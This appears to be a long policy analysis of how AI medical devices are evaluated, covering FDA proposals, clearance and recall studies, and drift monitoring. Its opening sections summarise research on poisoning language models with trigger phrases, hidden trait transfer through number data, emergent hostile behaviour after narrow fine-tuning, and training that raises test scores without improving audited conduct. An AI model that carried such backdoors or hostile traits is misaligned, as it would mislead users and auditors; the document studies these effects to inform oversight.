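Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) later trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared, as reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The study did not test medical misinformation, but if it works the same way, a certificate stating that 99.999% of the text is sound would offer less protection as datasets grow.

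### A trait passed on through numbers

A doctor who opened one of the false articles in Alber and colleagues' experiment could have recognised it as false. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) describe training data in which a reader would find nothing wrong. They instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers in the right format, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before fine-tuning.

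The same thing happened when the researchers used a teacher that earlier training had made hostile to people, even though they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the data. The student gave harmful or hostile answers to nearly 10% of neutral questions, compared with none for the original model and less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers. Language models asked to look for the trait in the data could not reliably find it.

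A short calculation suggests why this is possible. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher acquires its trait through a small change in them, d. Its outputs on any given input then change by about Jd, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A student that takes one small step towards matching those outputs, measured by squared error, changes its own weights in the direction

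s = JᵀJd

The overlap between the two changes is d · s = |Jd|², which can't be negative. The student's step therefore points partly towards the teacher's change, unless that change has no effect on the outputs for that input, in which case the overlap is zero. This holds whether or not the input is related to the trait.

The calculation also gives a reason to expect the effect to fail when the student starts with different weights from the teacher. Its outputs then differ from the teacher's for many other reasons, and the overlap is no longer a square. In the experiments, numbers from one of OpenAI's GPT models changed copies of the same model but not a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* that small changes, such as rewording the prompts, usually suppressed the effect even between copies.

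For a medical device, the danger comes from synthetic data. A company short of real conversations might have a language model write 10,000 consultations, ask doctors to remove every error, and fine-tune another copy of the same model on the rest. Despite the doctors' check, the copy could still acquire unwanted behaviour from the first model. Cloud and colleagues tested the transfer of animal preferences and hostile behaviour, so it is not known whether a clinical behaviour, such as giving less weight to some patients' reports of pain, would transfer in the same way.

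Knowing where the data came from is more useful here than reading it. If an auditor learns which model wrote the consultations, and that the device uses the same model, they know to ask for tests of that model's known faults. Schwabe and colleagues' framework covers doubtful sources, but an auditor would have to treat a model that writes flawless text as doubtful.

### Narrow training with broad effects

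Even when auditors can see what is wrong with a dataset, they may not foresee how a model trained on it will behave. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code without warning the user. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to eight selected questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original model never did.

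In one control, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the users had asked for it, for example to teach a class on computer security. Models trained on this version did not turn hostile. An auditor who counted security flaws would give both datasets the same score. The datasets differ in what the requests imply about the intentions behind the answers.

Medical data can have the same effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. The models gave misaligned answers to general questions up to 40% of the time while remaining almost always coherent. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI also found the effect with incorrect health advice and could largely reverse it by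 fine-tuning the model on a few hundred good examples.

This evidence supports data checks more than it may seem to, because a doctor reading the bad medical advice would reject it before the model could learn from it. The doctor could not, however, estimate the damage the advice would do if it got through, because an error rate for medical answers does not show how the model will respond to a question about power or money. Once bad advice has entered the training data, testing the device only on medical questions is not enough.

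Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species (*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, 2025). The model then behaved as if it were in the 19th century, and described the electrical telegraph as a recent invention. An auditor assessing timeliness would probably have noticed the old names but might well have called them harmless. Something similar might happen to a model that a hospital fine-tunes on decades of its own letters, although nobody has shown this effect in medical records.

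### Training on cases like the test

Developers can also train models to behave well, and again it is hard to tell from the data how far that behaviour will carry over to other situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, compared several kinds of training data. They measured how often older Claude models misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, and separately audited the models' behaviour in other situations.

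Training on cases that resembled the test dilemmas improved the models' scores on the test but not in the audits. Data that looked less relevant generalised better. Training a model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas reduced the model's misbehaviour on the test almost to zero. Documents explaining the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did stories about AI systems that behave well.

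The training data would have misled both an auditor, who would naturally regard the cases closest to the test as the most relevant, and a regulator, who would naturally take the improved score as proof that those cases had worked. The study concerns ethical conduct rather than medical accuracy, so we can't infer from it how a diagnostic chatbot would respond to similar training. But it is a reason to keep some tests unlike anything in the training data. This matters more for language models than for a sepsis alert, because people can ask a language model almost anything.

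### What the FDA proposes to evaluate

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper released on 18 August 2026, describes an approach that would judge devices mainly by how they behave. The agency would evaluate the finished device as patients or doctors will use it, not the foundation model alone. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the agency doubts its traditional method of testing a representative sample of inputs will work, because the range of inputs may be "too large for such testing to be practical". The discussion paper is not guidance and imposes no requirements, and the FDA leaves open whether it would need new legal powers.

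The paper rates the risk of each function on two axes. One is how independently the software acts, and it has four levels: giving information, directing the user towards an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The other is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies bring such devices to market, reports these examples from the paper:

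| What the software does | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Advises a person | Hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy | Whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or how to adjust an insulin dose |
| Acts alone | Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed streptococcal infection | Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

A maker could not lower the rating by adding "talk to your doctor" to a specific recommendation. Functions for patients may be rated higher than the same functions for doctors, because patients are less able to notice a mistake. The FDA would also count harm from excessive caution, so a chatbot that told every user to go to hospital would not be rated safe.

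Makers would provide two kinds of evidence before sale. The first is benchmarking, or testing the device outside the clinic with reusable sets of questions and cases. The paper lists ten elements to test, including whether the device recognises emergencies, indicates when it is uncertain, calculates doses correctly, gives the same answer when a question is reworded, and works equally well for people with different dialects. Makers would set the methods, scoring rules and pass marks in advance, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026).

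The second part, clinical confirmation, covers what benchmarks may miss. A maker could test the device on past patients' questions, run it silently alongside normal care, have actors play patients, ask clinicians to judge its answers in real cases, or conduct a prospective study. The FDA does not suggest that every device needs a prospective study.

According to the law firm WSGR, the FDA is considering three kinds of checks after sale. Makers could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and whenever the underlying model changes, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and look for drift in the inputs or the performance. The FDA had already asked in 2025 how to measure AI devices' performance in real use, and the American Hospital Association responded (AHA, 2025).

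Alber and colleagues' poisoned models passed the standard benchmarks, so benchmarking would not automatically solve the problem they found. Innolitics reports that the FDA recognises another weakness of benchmarks, called contamination. If a public benchmark's questions are already in the training text, a model may have memorised the answers. A device maker who can't see the training text can't rule this out, so even a purely behavioural test depends on knowing something about the data. The FDA asks whether independent organisations could keep test sets secret, which would largely avoid contamination.

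The FDA would also let a language model grade the answers if the model met the same standards of independence as a human expert. This would make large tests affordable. But harmful answers are rare, as brain bleeds are, so even a small error rate in grading could distort the results, as GPT-4o's errors may have done in the haemorrhage study. If 10 of 1,000 answers were harmful, a grader that wrongly flagged 3% of the other 990 would add about 30 false cases. Clinicians would have to check the flagged answers and a sample of those that passed.

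The closest thing in the paper to a data-quality certificate is a voluntary master file. The developer of a foundation model could use it to give the FDA confidential information about the model, and device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission. It could include the origin of the training data, known failures in healthcare and a commitment to announce updates. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

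Reviewers could learn from such a file whether medical text came from the open web, or which model generated the synthetic data, if developers disclose this information. The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". A developer that sells mainly to other industries has little to gain from describing training data it guards closely, and the device makers who most need the information may be too small to insist on disclosure.

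### Responses to the proposal

RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments, which gave conflicting advice. Commenters disagreed most sharply about the FDA's question of whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

Innolitics, which would probably gain from faster clearances, strongly favours this exchange. It argues that a study done months before launch tests one version of the device on one group of patients, while monitoring continues and can find failures nobody predicted. The cases of drift described earlier support this. But monitoring finds a failure only after the device has been used on patients, and it may need many conversations. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, clinicians who review 500 random answers have a 39% chance of seeing at least one. The exchange therefore seems easier to defend for advice about poison ivy than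 for advice about insulin doses.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the FDA will follow through. The agency's existing guidance already allows data collected after sale to settle some questions about effectiveness, but in Lenz's experience the FDA has been reluctant to use it that way. Lenz also objects that the FDA's discussion paper does not explain how a maker should specify correct behaviour for a device whose answers vary. Without that specification, there is no basis for a pass mark. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA also does not say how much evidence each combination of independence and harm would require.

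The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports the two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a device on them. It worries that sharp boundaries would lead companies to design products around the categories instead of the risks. It also objects to broad claims of "competency" and prefers tests of specific tasks under defined conditions. That caution seems justified, because a licensing exam helps us judge a doctor partly through what we know about other doctors who passed it, and language models can fail in ways that doctors do not. However, task tests alone would have missed the hostile answers from models trained on bad medical advice, so makers also need tests well outside the intended task.

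Others dispute the standard of comparison. Pennic (2026), in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*, reports that a telemedicine group wants the FDA to compare a device with the care its users would realistically get. In many rural areas, that means a wait of months or no care at all. This comparison is reasonable for deciding whether a device should be sold, but the answer could differ from one district to the next. A hospital with specialists on call would need to repeat the comparison for its own patients.

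*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them. That is true of the finished device, but a maker that rents the underlying model may not know when the model changes. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA is asking how makers should detect such changes. Innolitics has proposed rerunning a fixed set of tests every night. A contract that fixes the model version and requires notice of any update would be more reliable, because the nightly tests can reveal only changes that affect the answers to their own questions.

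## What US device clearances and recalls show

Most AI devices on the US market are scan readers and similar tools that the FDA regulates under its ordinary rules for medical devices. The agency publishes a summary for each device and keeps public databases of recalls and reported problems, so researchers can compare, at least roughly, what makers disclosed before sale with what went wrong afterwards.

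The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries after its 4 September 2026 update, according to the software vendor IntuitionLabs. Independent trackers cited by IntuitionLabs counted 1,451 devices authorised by the end of 2025. The true number is probably higher, because the FDA finds devices by searching public summaries for AI-related terms and warns that the list is not comprehensive.

### How a device reaches the market

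Nearly all of these devices went through a procedure called 510(k). FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* puts the share at 96% of the 1,247 devices then listed. Under 510(k), the maker must show that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The maker of a new kind of device with no predicate can use the De Novo route, but must demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently.

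A company with a new detector for brain bleeds, for example, can name an older detector as its predicate. It would typically run the new detector on stored scans that radiologists have already read, and report the sensitivity and specificity. The 510(k) procedure does not require a test on new patients. The evidence at clearance is therefore partly about how the device behaves, but usually on past patients whom the maker selected.

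The FDA does not issue a separate certificate for a device's training data. The agency says its review includes "an evaluation of appropriate study diversity" (AuntMinnie, *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*), which presumably refers to the patients in the maker's studies. Draft guidance from January 2025 goes further, recommending that makers describe how they collected, cleaned and labelled their data and how well the data represent the intended patients. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finishing it a priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, 2026).

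Comparing each device with an earlier one also allows small losses to add up. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) warns that gaps in the evidence can pass along a chain of predicates. In a hypothetical case, if each new detector is allowed to be up to 2 percentage points less sensitive than its predicate, sensitivity could drop from 95% to 85% over five generations without any device failing its comparison.

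### What the public summaries leave out

The summaries omit most of what applicants submit, according to Carey, in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* gives figures for 691 devices:

| Information about the maker's study | Summaries that do not report it |
|---|---|
| Study design | 323 (47%) |
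| Sample size | 368 (53%) |
| Timing of data collection | 386 (56%) |
| Number of sites | 564 (82%) |
| Demographic characteristics of the participants | 660 (96%) |

Among the summaries that reported the number of test sites, the median was four, and about three quarters reported two or more. So only 14% to 18% of all the summaries document a test at more than one site. The median reported sample size was 300. If 30 of 300 patients had the condition, a measured sensitivity of 90% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Six of the 691 devices were tested in a randomised trial.

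Makers may have sent the FDA much of the missing information, so the gaps don't show that the studies were poor. But hospitals usually can't tell from the public record whether a device was tested on patients like theirs. Even a data-quality certificate that only described the patients and sites would improve on most of these summaries.

Reporting was still sparse for newer devices. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers 168 devices from 2024, about two thirds of the 253 FDA Law Blog later counted for that year. Only 15.5% of the devices' summaries reported race or ethnicity, and fewer than a fifth gave complete figures for sensitivity and specificity.

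Lunde searched a trial registry and the medical literature for evidence on the 1,357 devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been studied for outcomes that matter to patients, such as deaths or readmissions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend prospective trials for finding out whether a model helps patients. Lunde's search could have missed trials that don't name the device, but it would have to have missed a great many for prospective trials to be common among these devices.

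### Recalls and missing clinical studies

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) comes closest to linking evidence at clearance with later failure. Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them (6.3%). A recall may take a device off the market, but it can also be a correction, such as a software fix, made while hospitals keep using the device.

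The makers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors, 44 to delayed or lost function, 14 to physical hazards and 13 to biochemical hazards. Faults in the training data could have contributed to some of the diagnostic or measurement errors, but they are unlikely to have caused the physical or biochemical hazards.

Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. That share exaggerates how early recalls come, because many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall. Lee and colleagues also made an estimate that allows for this, in which 96.6% of devices had no recall after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. About 3.4% of devices therefore had a first recall in the first year, compared with about 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that. This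 pattern suggests faults that were present at the time of sale, or that appeared as soon as hospitals began to use the device, more than slow drift.

The researchers then used the FDA summaries to sort the devices by the type of clinical validation the maker had reported: none, a test on past data or a prospective trial. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after the researchers adjusted for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty. Because recalls were rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of risks.

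Clinical validation in this study means testing the device, so the result is not about the quality of the training data. If the association is causal, it supports testing a device's behaviour before sale, but it does not show whether certifying the training data would have the same benefit.

Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push such companies to launch products too early. Or their products may be in more hospitals, where more people can notice a fault. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

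### Hardware and other explanations

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined a similar set of 903 devices, authorised up to August 2024. They counted 43 recalled devices, compared with 60 in the earlier study. The gap is large for two lists that mostly overlap, and may come partly from differences in how the teams matched recalls to devices.

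| Characteristic | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information on clinical study missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software alone | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

The first three rows are consistent with the earlier result. Makers recalled 30 of the 398 devices without a reported study (7.5%), about three times the share among devices with a reported study. But the last two rows show an even larger difference, and Lee and colleagues did not adjust for it. A company might recall a scanner because of an electrical fault, and might never have needed a clinical study to get it cleared. Such a scanner would add to the association between missing studies and recalls even if its AI worked perfectly.

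For hardware to explain the whole difference, about 215 of the 239 combined devices (90%) would have to be among those without a reported study. A split that uneven seems unlikely, but a milder one could explain a good part of the association.

Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware and many other characteristics at once and reported hazard ratios, which compare how quickly recalls occur in two groups. Devices that combine software with hardware had a hazard ratio of 4.45 (95% credible interval 1.92 to 10.66). Devices with missing information about a clinical study had a ratio of 1.39 (0.84 to 3.52), an interval that includes 1, which would mean no difference. Ren and colleagues still describe these devices as more likely to be recalled, because their threshold was an 80% probability that the ratio is above 1.

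The adjusted figure of 1.39 may be too low. The model also adjusts for problems reported after sale. If poor testing leads to more of these problems, and the problems lead to recalls, this adjustment hides part of the effect of poor testing. The statistical method is also designed to pull weak associations towards zero, to reduce the risk of mistaking chance for a real association. Since the 2.8 is probably too high and the 1.39 may be too low, a modest real association is still plausible.

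Even the unadjusted association would be a poor guide for a hospital choosing a device. Of the 43 recalled devices, 30 had no reported study (a sensitivity of 70%), but those 30 were only 7.5% of the 398 devices without one (the positive predictive value). A hospital that rejected every device without a reported study would have turned away 368 that had no recall, and could still have bought one of the 13 recalled devices that had a reported study.

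Summaries that report a study may still give few details about it. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, which covers the same 903 devices, found that only four of those 13 summaries described the study's design in detail. One gave results by sex and two by age.

### What recall records miss

A recall begins only after someone notices a fault and connects it with the device. Researchers had to compare the output of the haemorrhage detector described earlier with radiologists' reports to learn how many bleeds it was missing. A radiologist who finds a bleed that the software missed has little reason to report the software's error, since the patient still gets the right diagnosis.

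Many faults seem to go unreported. Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE, the FDA's database of device problems, and safety notices from 18 European countries, and found no report in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. The search may have missed some reports filed under other names, but the databases are clearly incomplete even for devices with known faults.

Existing reports often concern how people use a device. Of the 31 devices with a reported usage problem, 12 had a recall, and the adjusted hazard ratio was 3.33, with a wide interval (0.97 to 10.71). Ren and colleagues suggest that such problems may arise when hospitals use a device in settings unlike the original one. An auditor who saw only the training data could not foresee how staff at a particular hospital would use the device.

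None of these studies scored the quality of the training data and compared it with later errors. The closest evidence is in Ren and colleagues' study, which counted the devices whose documents reported research from the design and training phase. Makers recalled one of those 91 devices (1.1%) and 42 of the other 812 (5.2%). The difference could be due to chance: if reporting such research made no difference, one recall or none among the 91 would still happen about 6% of the time. The figures are also not adjusted for hardware, and a device whose documents report development research doesn't necessarily have good training data.

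US public records are a poor basis for a better study. Researchers would need a measure of each device's data quality, which the summaries rarely provide, and its error rate in use, which nobody has to publish. The adverse-event reports don't provide either one. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* found that information in MAUDE, the FDA's database of these reports, was often missing, inaccurate or vague, and that the reports contained nothing on the size, origin or representativeness of the training and validation data.

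### Updates approved in advance

A maker that retrains a device's model after the device is on sale normally needs a new clearance if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will carry out and test each one, and what the risks are. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the maker can release any update that follows it without applying again.

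For example, the maker of a model that predicts kidney injury might expect the condition to become less common, as it did in the US veterans' hospitals. Its plan could allow a yearly recalibration, specify which records to use, and set a limit on the gap between predicted and observed cases. The maker could release only updates within that limit to hospitals. A change outside the plan, such as extending the model to children, would need its own submission.

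Such a plan is closer to a behavioural guarantee than a data-quality certificate is, because every new version has to meet stated limits on its errors. But if the maker tests each update on the same stored records from before the first sale, the test can't reveal concept drift that has happened since. Repeated attempts also weaken the test. If a version that ought to fail has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a maker that tries ten such versions, each on fresh test patients, has a 40% chance of getting at least one through. A good plan would therefore limit the number of attempts or require a stricter test after each failure.

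Makers reported having one of these plans for only 28 (16.7%) of the 168 devices from 2024. The FDA issued guidance on the plans that year, so the share may have risen since.

The Australian company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt some radiology software from 510(k) premarket review if the maker already had a related device cleared. In return, makers would have to monitor their products after sale, be open about them and train users. The FDA refused on 17 September 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批* (康, 2026). Its order covers four types of software, including programs that detect cancer and programs that alert doctors to urgent findings. The FDA found that neither the petition nor the public comments had shown that this review was unnecessary.

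The FDA's refusal of Harrison.ai's proposal seems right. The proposal relied partly on a maker's record with earlier products, but D'Amour and colleagues found that retraining a model even on identical data can change how it behaves on new patients. A company's last product is even weaker evidence of how its next one will behave. The FDA nonetheless raises a similar exchange in its discussion paper on generative AI, so it has not ruled out the idea for every kind of device.

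### Training-data descriptions in records software

Hospitals get some predictive models, such as Epic's sepsis alert, as part of their patient-record software. The US health department runs a certification program for such software, and a January 2024 rule, HTI-1, added requirements for predictive tools. Since January 2025, a vendor that supplies a predictive tool with certified software has had to give users a description of the tool. The description covers which patients the training data included and excluded, how well the data represent different demographic groups, and how relevant the data are to the tool's intended setting. It also covers how the vendor tested the tool, including any results from outside data.

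The rule requires disclosure and sets no minimum quality. A vendor could comply by stating that its data came from one hospital and that nobody had tested the model elsewhere. A hospital would still benefit from reading that before it switched the model on. Hospitals could have learned from such a description that the records for the first Epic sepsis model came from only three health systems. They could then have asked whether their own patients were similar, and tested the model if they weren't. They could not have learned from the description what the model's AUROC would be at their own hospital.

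According to ECRI, a US patient-safety nonprofit that evaluates medical devices, a later proposed rule, HTI-5, would remove more than half of the scheme's certification criteria, including requirements on clinical decision support. The rule was still a proposal when ECRI responded in February 2026. Without the requirement, a hospital could ask for the same description in its vendor contract, but a small hospital would have little power to insist.

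### The FDA's turn to performance in use

On 30 September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure and evaluate AI devices in real use. In the FDA's view, the usual retrospective tests and static benchmarks give a baseline but are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing real-world conditions. If that is true of tests on the model itself, it must be at least as true of a certificate that describes only the training data.

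According to Mondaq, the FDA requested comment on performance metrics, data sources, monitoring tools, how people and AI interact, and what should trigger a new assessment of a device. It stressed that the request was not guidance and set no new expectations. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The American Hospital Association, which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other healthcare organisations, wanted the FDA to focus on higher-risk devices and address the lack of monitoring resources, particularly at rural hospitals and those that serve poorer patients (24x7).

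A year later, ECRI (2026) announced in a press release of 3 December that it had won an FDA contract to monitor the real-world performance of AI devices. According to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026), a group of US hospitals will advise on the work, and ECRI will analyse 12 months of data from devices in use. It will publish the results in independent evaluation reports and on public interactive dashboards. Hospital recruitment runs until March 2027, so if data collection starts after that, a full year of data won't be available before spring 2028.

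The project could provide data that the recall studies lack on how the same device performs at several hospitals over time. Hospitals that volunteer may have more staff and better records than most, so their results could make a device look safer than it would be at a rural hospital without these advantages. Twelve months should be long enough to detect a sudden failure, like the one in Boston after the records system changed, but not a slow one, like the drift in the veterans' models.

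ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had described the contract two weeks earlier but gave no timetable and named no hospitals. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that he also wants suppliers to disclose, in something like a nutrition label, who was represented in the data used to develop and test a device. A hospital could use the label to judge which evidence applies to its patients and where it needs to run its own tests. Helping hospitals make these judgments is a sensible role for a data-quality certificate, and more modest than predicting the device's errors.

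ECRI has collected reports of faulty medical devices through its Problem Reporting Network since 1972, and the network now also accepts reports of errors involving AI. Hospitals and clinicians can report incidents confidentially and for free, and ECRI investigates each one. ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or compliance. In the previous year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

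These figures are not error rates, because they don't show how many outputs the AI tools produced. The tools encountered most often were programs that write up consultation notes, not diagnostic devices. The reporting network can't provide error rates either. It may well uncover a dangerous fault that tests before sale missed, but a device with few reports could be accurate, little used, or wrong in ways nobody has noticed.

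## What monitoring in use would have to measure

Incident reports can't provide an error rate, so a hospital has to collect its own evidence. It can do so at five points, from the data entering the model to what clinicians do with the result.

| What the hospital monitors | Typical statistic | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Distance between recent and older records | New scanners, changed codes, different patients | Concept drift, and whether a change matters |
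| Outputs | Share of patients flagged, average predicted risk | A surge or drop in alerts | Errors that leave the number of alerts unchanged |
| Performance | Sensitivity, positive predictive value and calibration, using confirmed outcomes | A rise in errors | Recent errors, because outcomes arrive late |
| Patient groups | The same measures within each group | Harm that an average hides | Groups that are very small or that nobody thought to define |
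| Clinicians' responses | Share of alerts acted on, time to treatment | Alerts that staff ignore or follow uncritically | Whether the model was right |

Inputs and outputs are the cheapest to monitor because nobody has to confirm a diagnosis, but they give only indirect evidence of errors.

### Inputs

A hospital that monitors inputs compares recent records with a reference set, usually from a period when it knew the model was working. It can also check individual records. Guan and colleagues point out that one extreme laboratory value or unreadable image can lead to a confident wrong prediction, even if patients as a group have not changed. Software can catch impossible values before they reach the model.

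Detecting a change in the whole population takes a statistical test. A common one, maximum mean discrepancy, turns each record into a list of numbers and measures the distance between the averages of two sets of records. To check whether chance could explain the distance, the software pools the records, splits them at random into two new sets many times, and counts how often the new sets are at least as far apart as the original ones. If that happens in less than 5% of the splits, the software raises an alarm.

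Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tried this on 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group between 2016 and 2020. A model estimated whether each image showed each of 14 findings. The drift detector used a compressed version of each image and the model's 14 outputs to compare 500 images from one period with 500 from an earlier one. The researchers also tracked the model's average AUROC across the findings.

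When COVID-19 arrived, the detector raised an alarm after some delay, while the AUROC hardly changed. Kore and colleagues rightly conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect drift. But a hospital cares about drift mainly as a warning of errors, and the steady AUROC may mean that the model still worked. This evidence isn't conclusive, because none of the 14 findings was COVID-19, and software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, which the pandemic could also have changed. Averages can also hide changes in performance on individual findings. When the researchers changed the mix of hospital sites, the averaged measures changed by less than 3%, but scores for individual findings changed more.

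In further tests with artificial shifts, the detector's sensitivity depended on which patients the researchers added and how many images each set contained. Replacing 5% of the recent set with patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but for inpatients or people over 65 it took 30%. With 4,000 images in each set, the detector responded once men replaced 40% of the recent set, but with 500 it never responded to extra men. A small hospital may need months to take 4,000 chest X-rays.

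An alarm also doesn't mean that the model has got worse. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, demonstrated this with a change that cannot affect a model's errors. The last step in their two X-ray models is

z = Wh + b

where h is a list of 1,024 internal features, z contains the five outputs under study, and training has fixed W and b. If the researchers add a change δ for which Wδ = 0, the features change but the outputs do not, because W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b. Five outputs restrict only five directions out of 1,024, so δ can point in any of the other 1,019. In a stricter version that preserved all 18 of each model's outputs, a monitor of the internal features raised an alarm in six tests out of six. A monitor of the outputs raised none.

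Badea and colleagues then altered the images in 30 more ordinary ways, such as blurring or rotating them. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. The average change in predicted probability best predicted how much the Brier score, the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, worsened. The feature monitors predicted this no better than assuming the average loss every time. However, a feature monitor ranked best for predicting losses in AUROC, so the best monitor depends on which kind of loss the hospital wants to predict. Both models performed worse on these images than the minimum the researchers had set in advance, so the ranking may not hold for better models. The algebra applies to any model whose last step has this form.

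A model can also become harmful when its inputs have not drifted. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of an expert group hosted by the UK's device regulator, the MHRA. One of its examples of concept drift is a new diagnostic threshold for HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar. Suppose a model flags 85 of 100 people with diabetes. If a lower threshold means that 30 more people count as having diabetes, and the model flags none of them, its sensitivity falls from 85% to 65%. The inputs and alerts have not changed, so no monitor can detect the fall without confirmed diagnoses.

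### Outputs

The simplest output statistic is the share of patients flagged. If a hospital usually gets 90 alerts per 1,000 patients, random variation would usually leave the count between about 72 and 108. A count of 150 would therefore be a clear sign of a change, and it would be available as soon as the thousandth patient has a score.

Rotalinti and colleagues describe a breast-screening AI system that recalled three times as many women after a software update to the mammography machines, although the AI itself had not changed. Counting recalls would have revealed the problem quickly.

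More alerts do not always mean more errors. Rotalinti and colleagues note that when the mix of patients changes, more of them may cross a treatment threshold, adding to the hospital's work, even though each patient's estimated risk is still sound. The hospital can to some extent distinguish a change in its patients from a change in the model by rerunning the model on the same stored cases, since any change in the answers must come from the software. Guan and colleagues cite a study that gave GPT-4 the same radiology exam questions several months apart and got a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of that may have been the model's ordinary randomness, so the hospital would also need to know how often the answers differ on the same day.

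In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested an output monitor on records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto-area hospitals from 2010 to 2020. Each day, their model predicted whether a patient on a general medical ward would die in hospital within two weeks. The monitor used maximum mean discrepancy to compare the model's predictions for two sets of patients, without using patient outcomes.

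The detector found a shift when a model trained at community hospitals moved to academic ones, where AUROC fell by 0.05 among patients aged 65 or over. It found no shift in the other direction. It also found shifts when one hospital changed how many BNP tests (used to diagnose heart failure) and D-dimer tests (used to rule out blood clots) it ordered. AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with nervous system diseases after the BNP change, and by 0.16 for those with digestive diseases after the D-dimer change. The reported margins of error come from training the model five times, so they do not account for the small number of patients in some groups.

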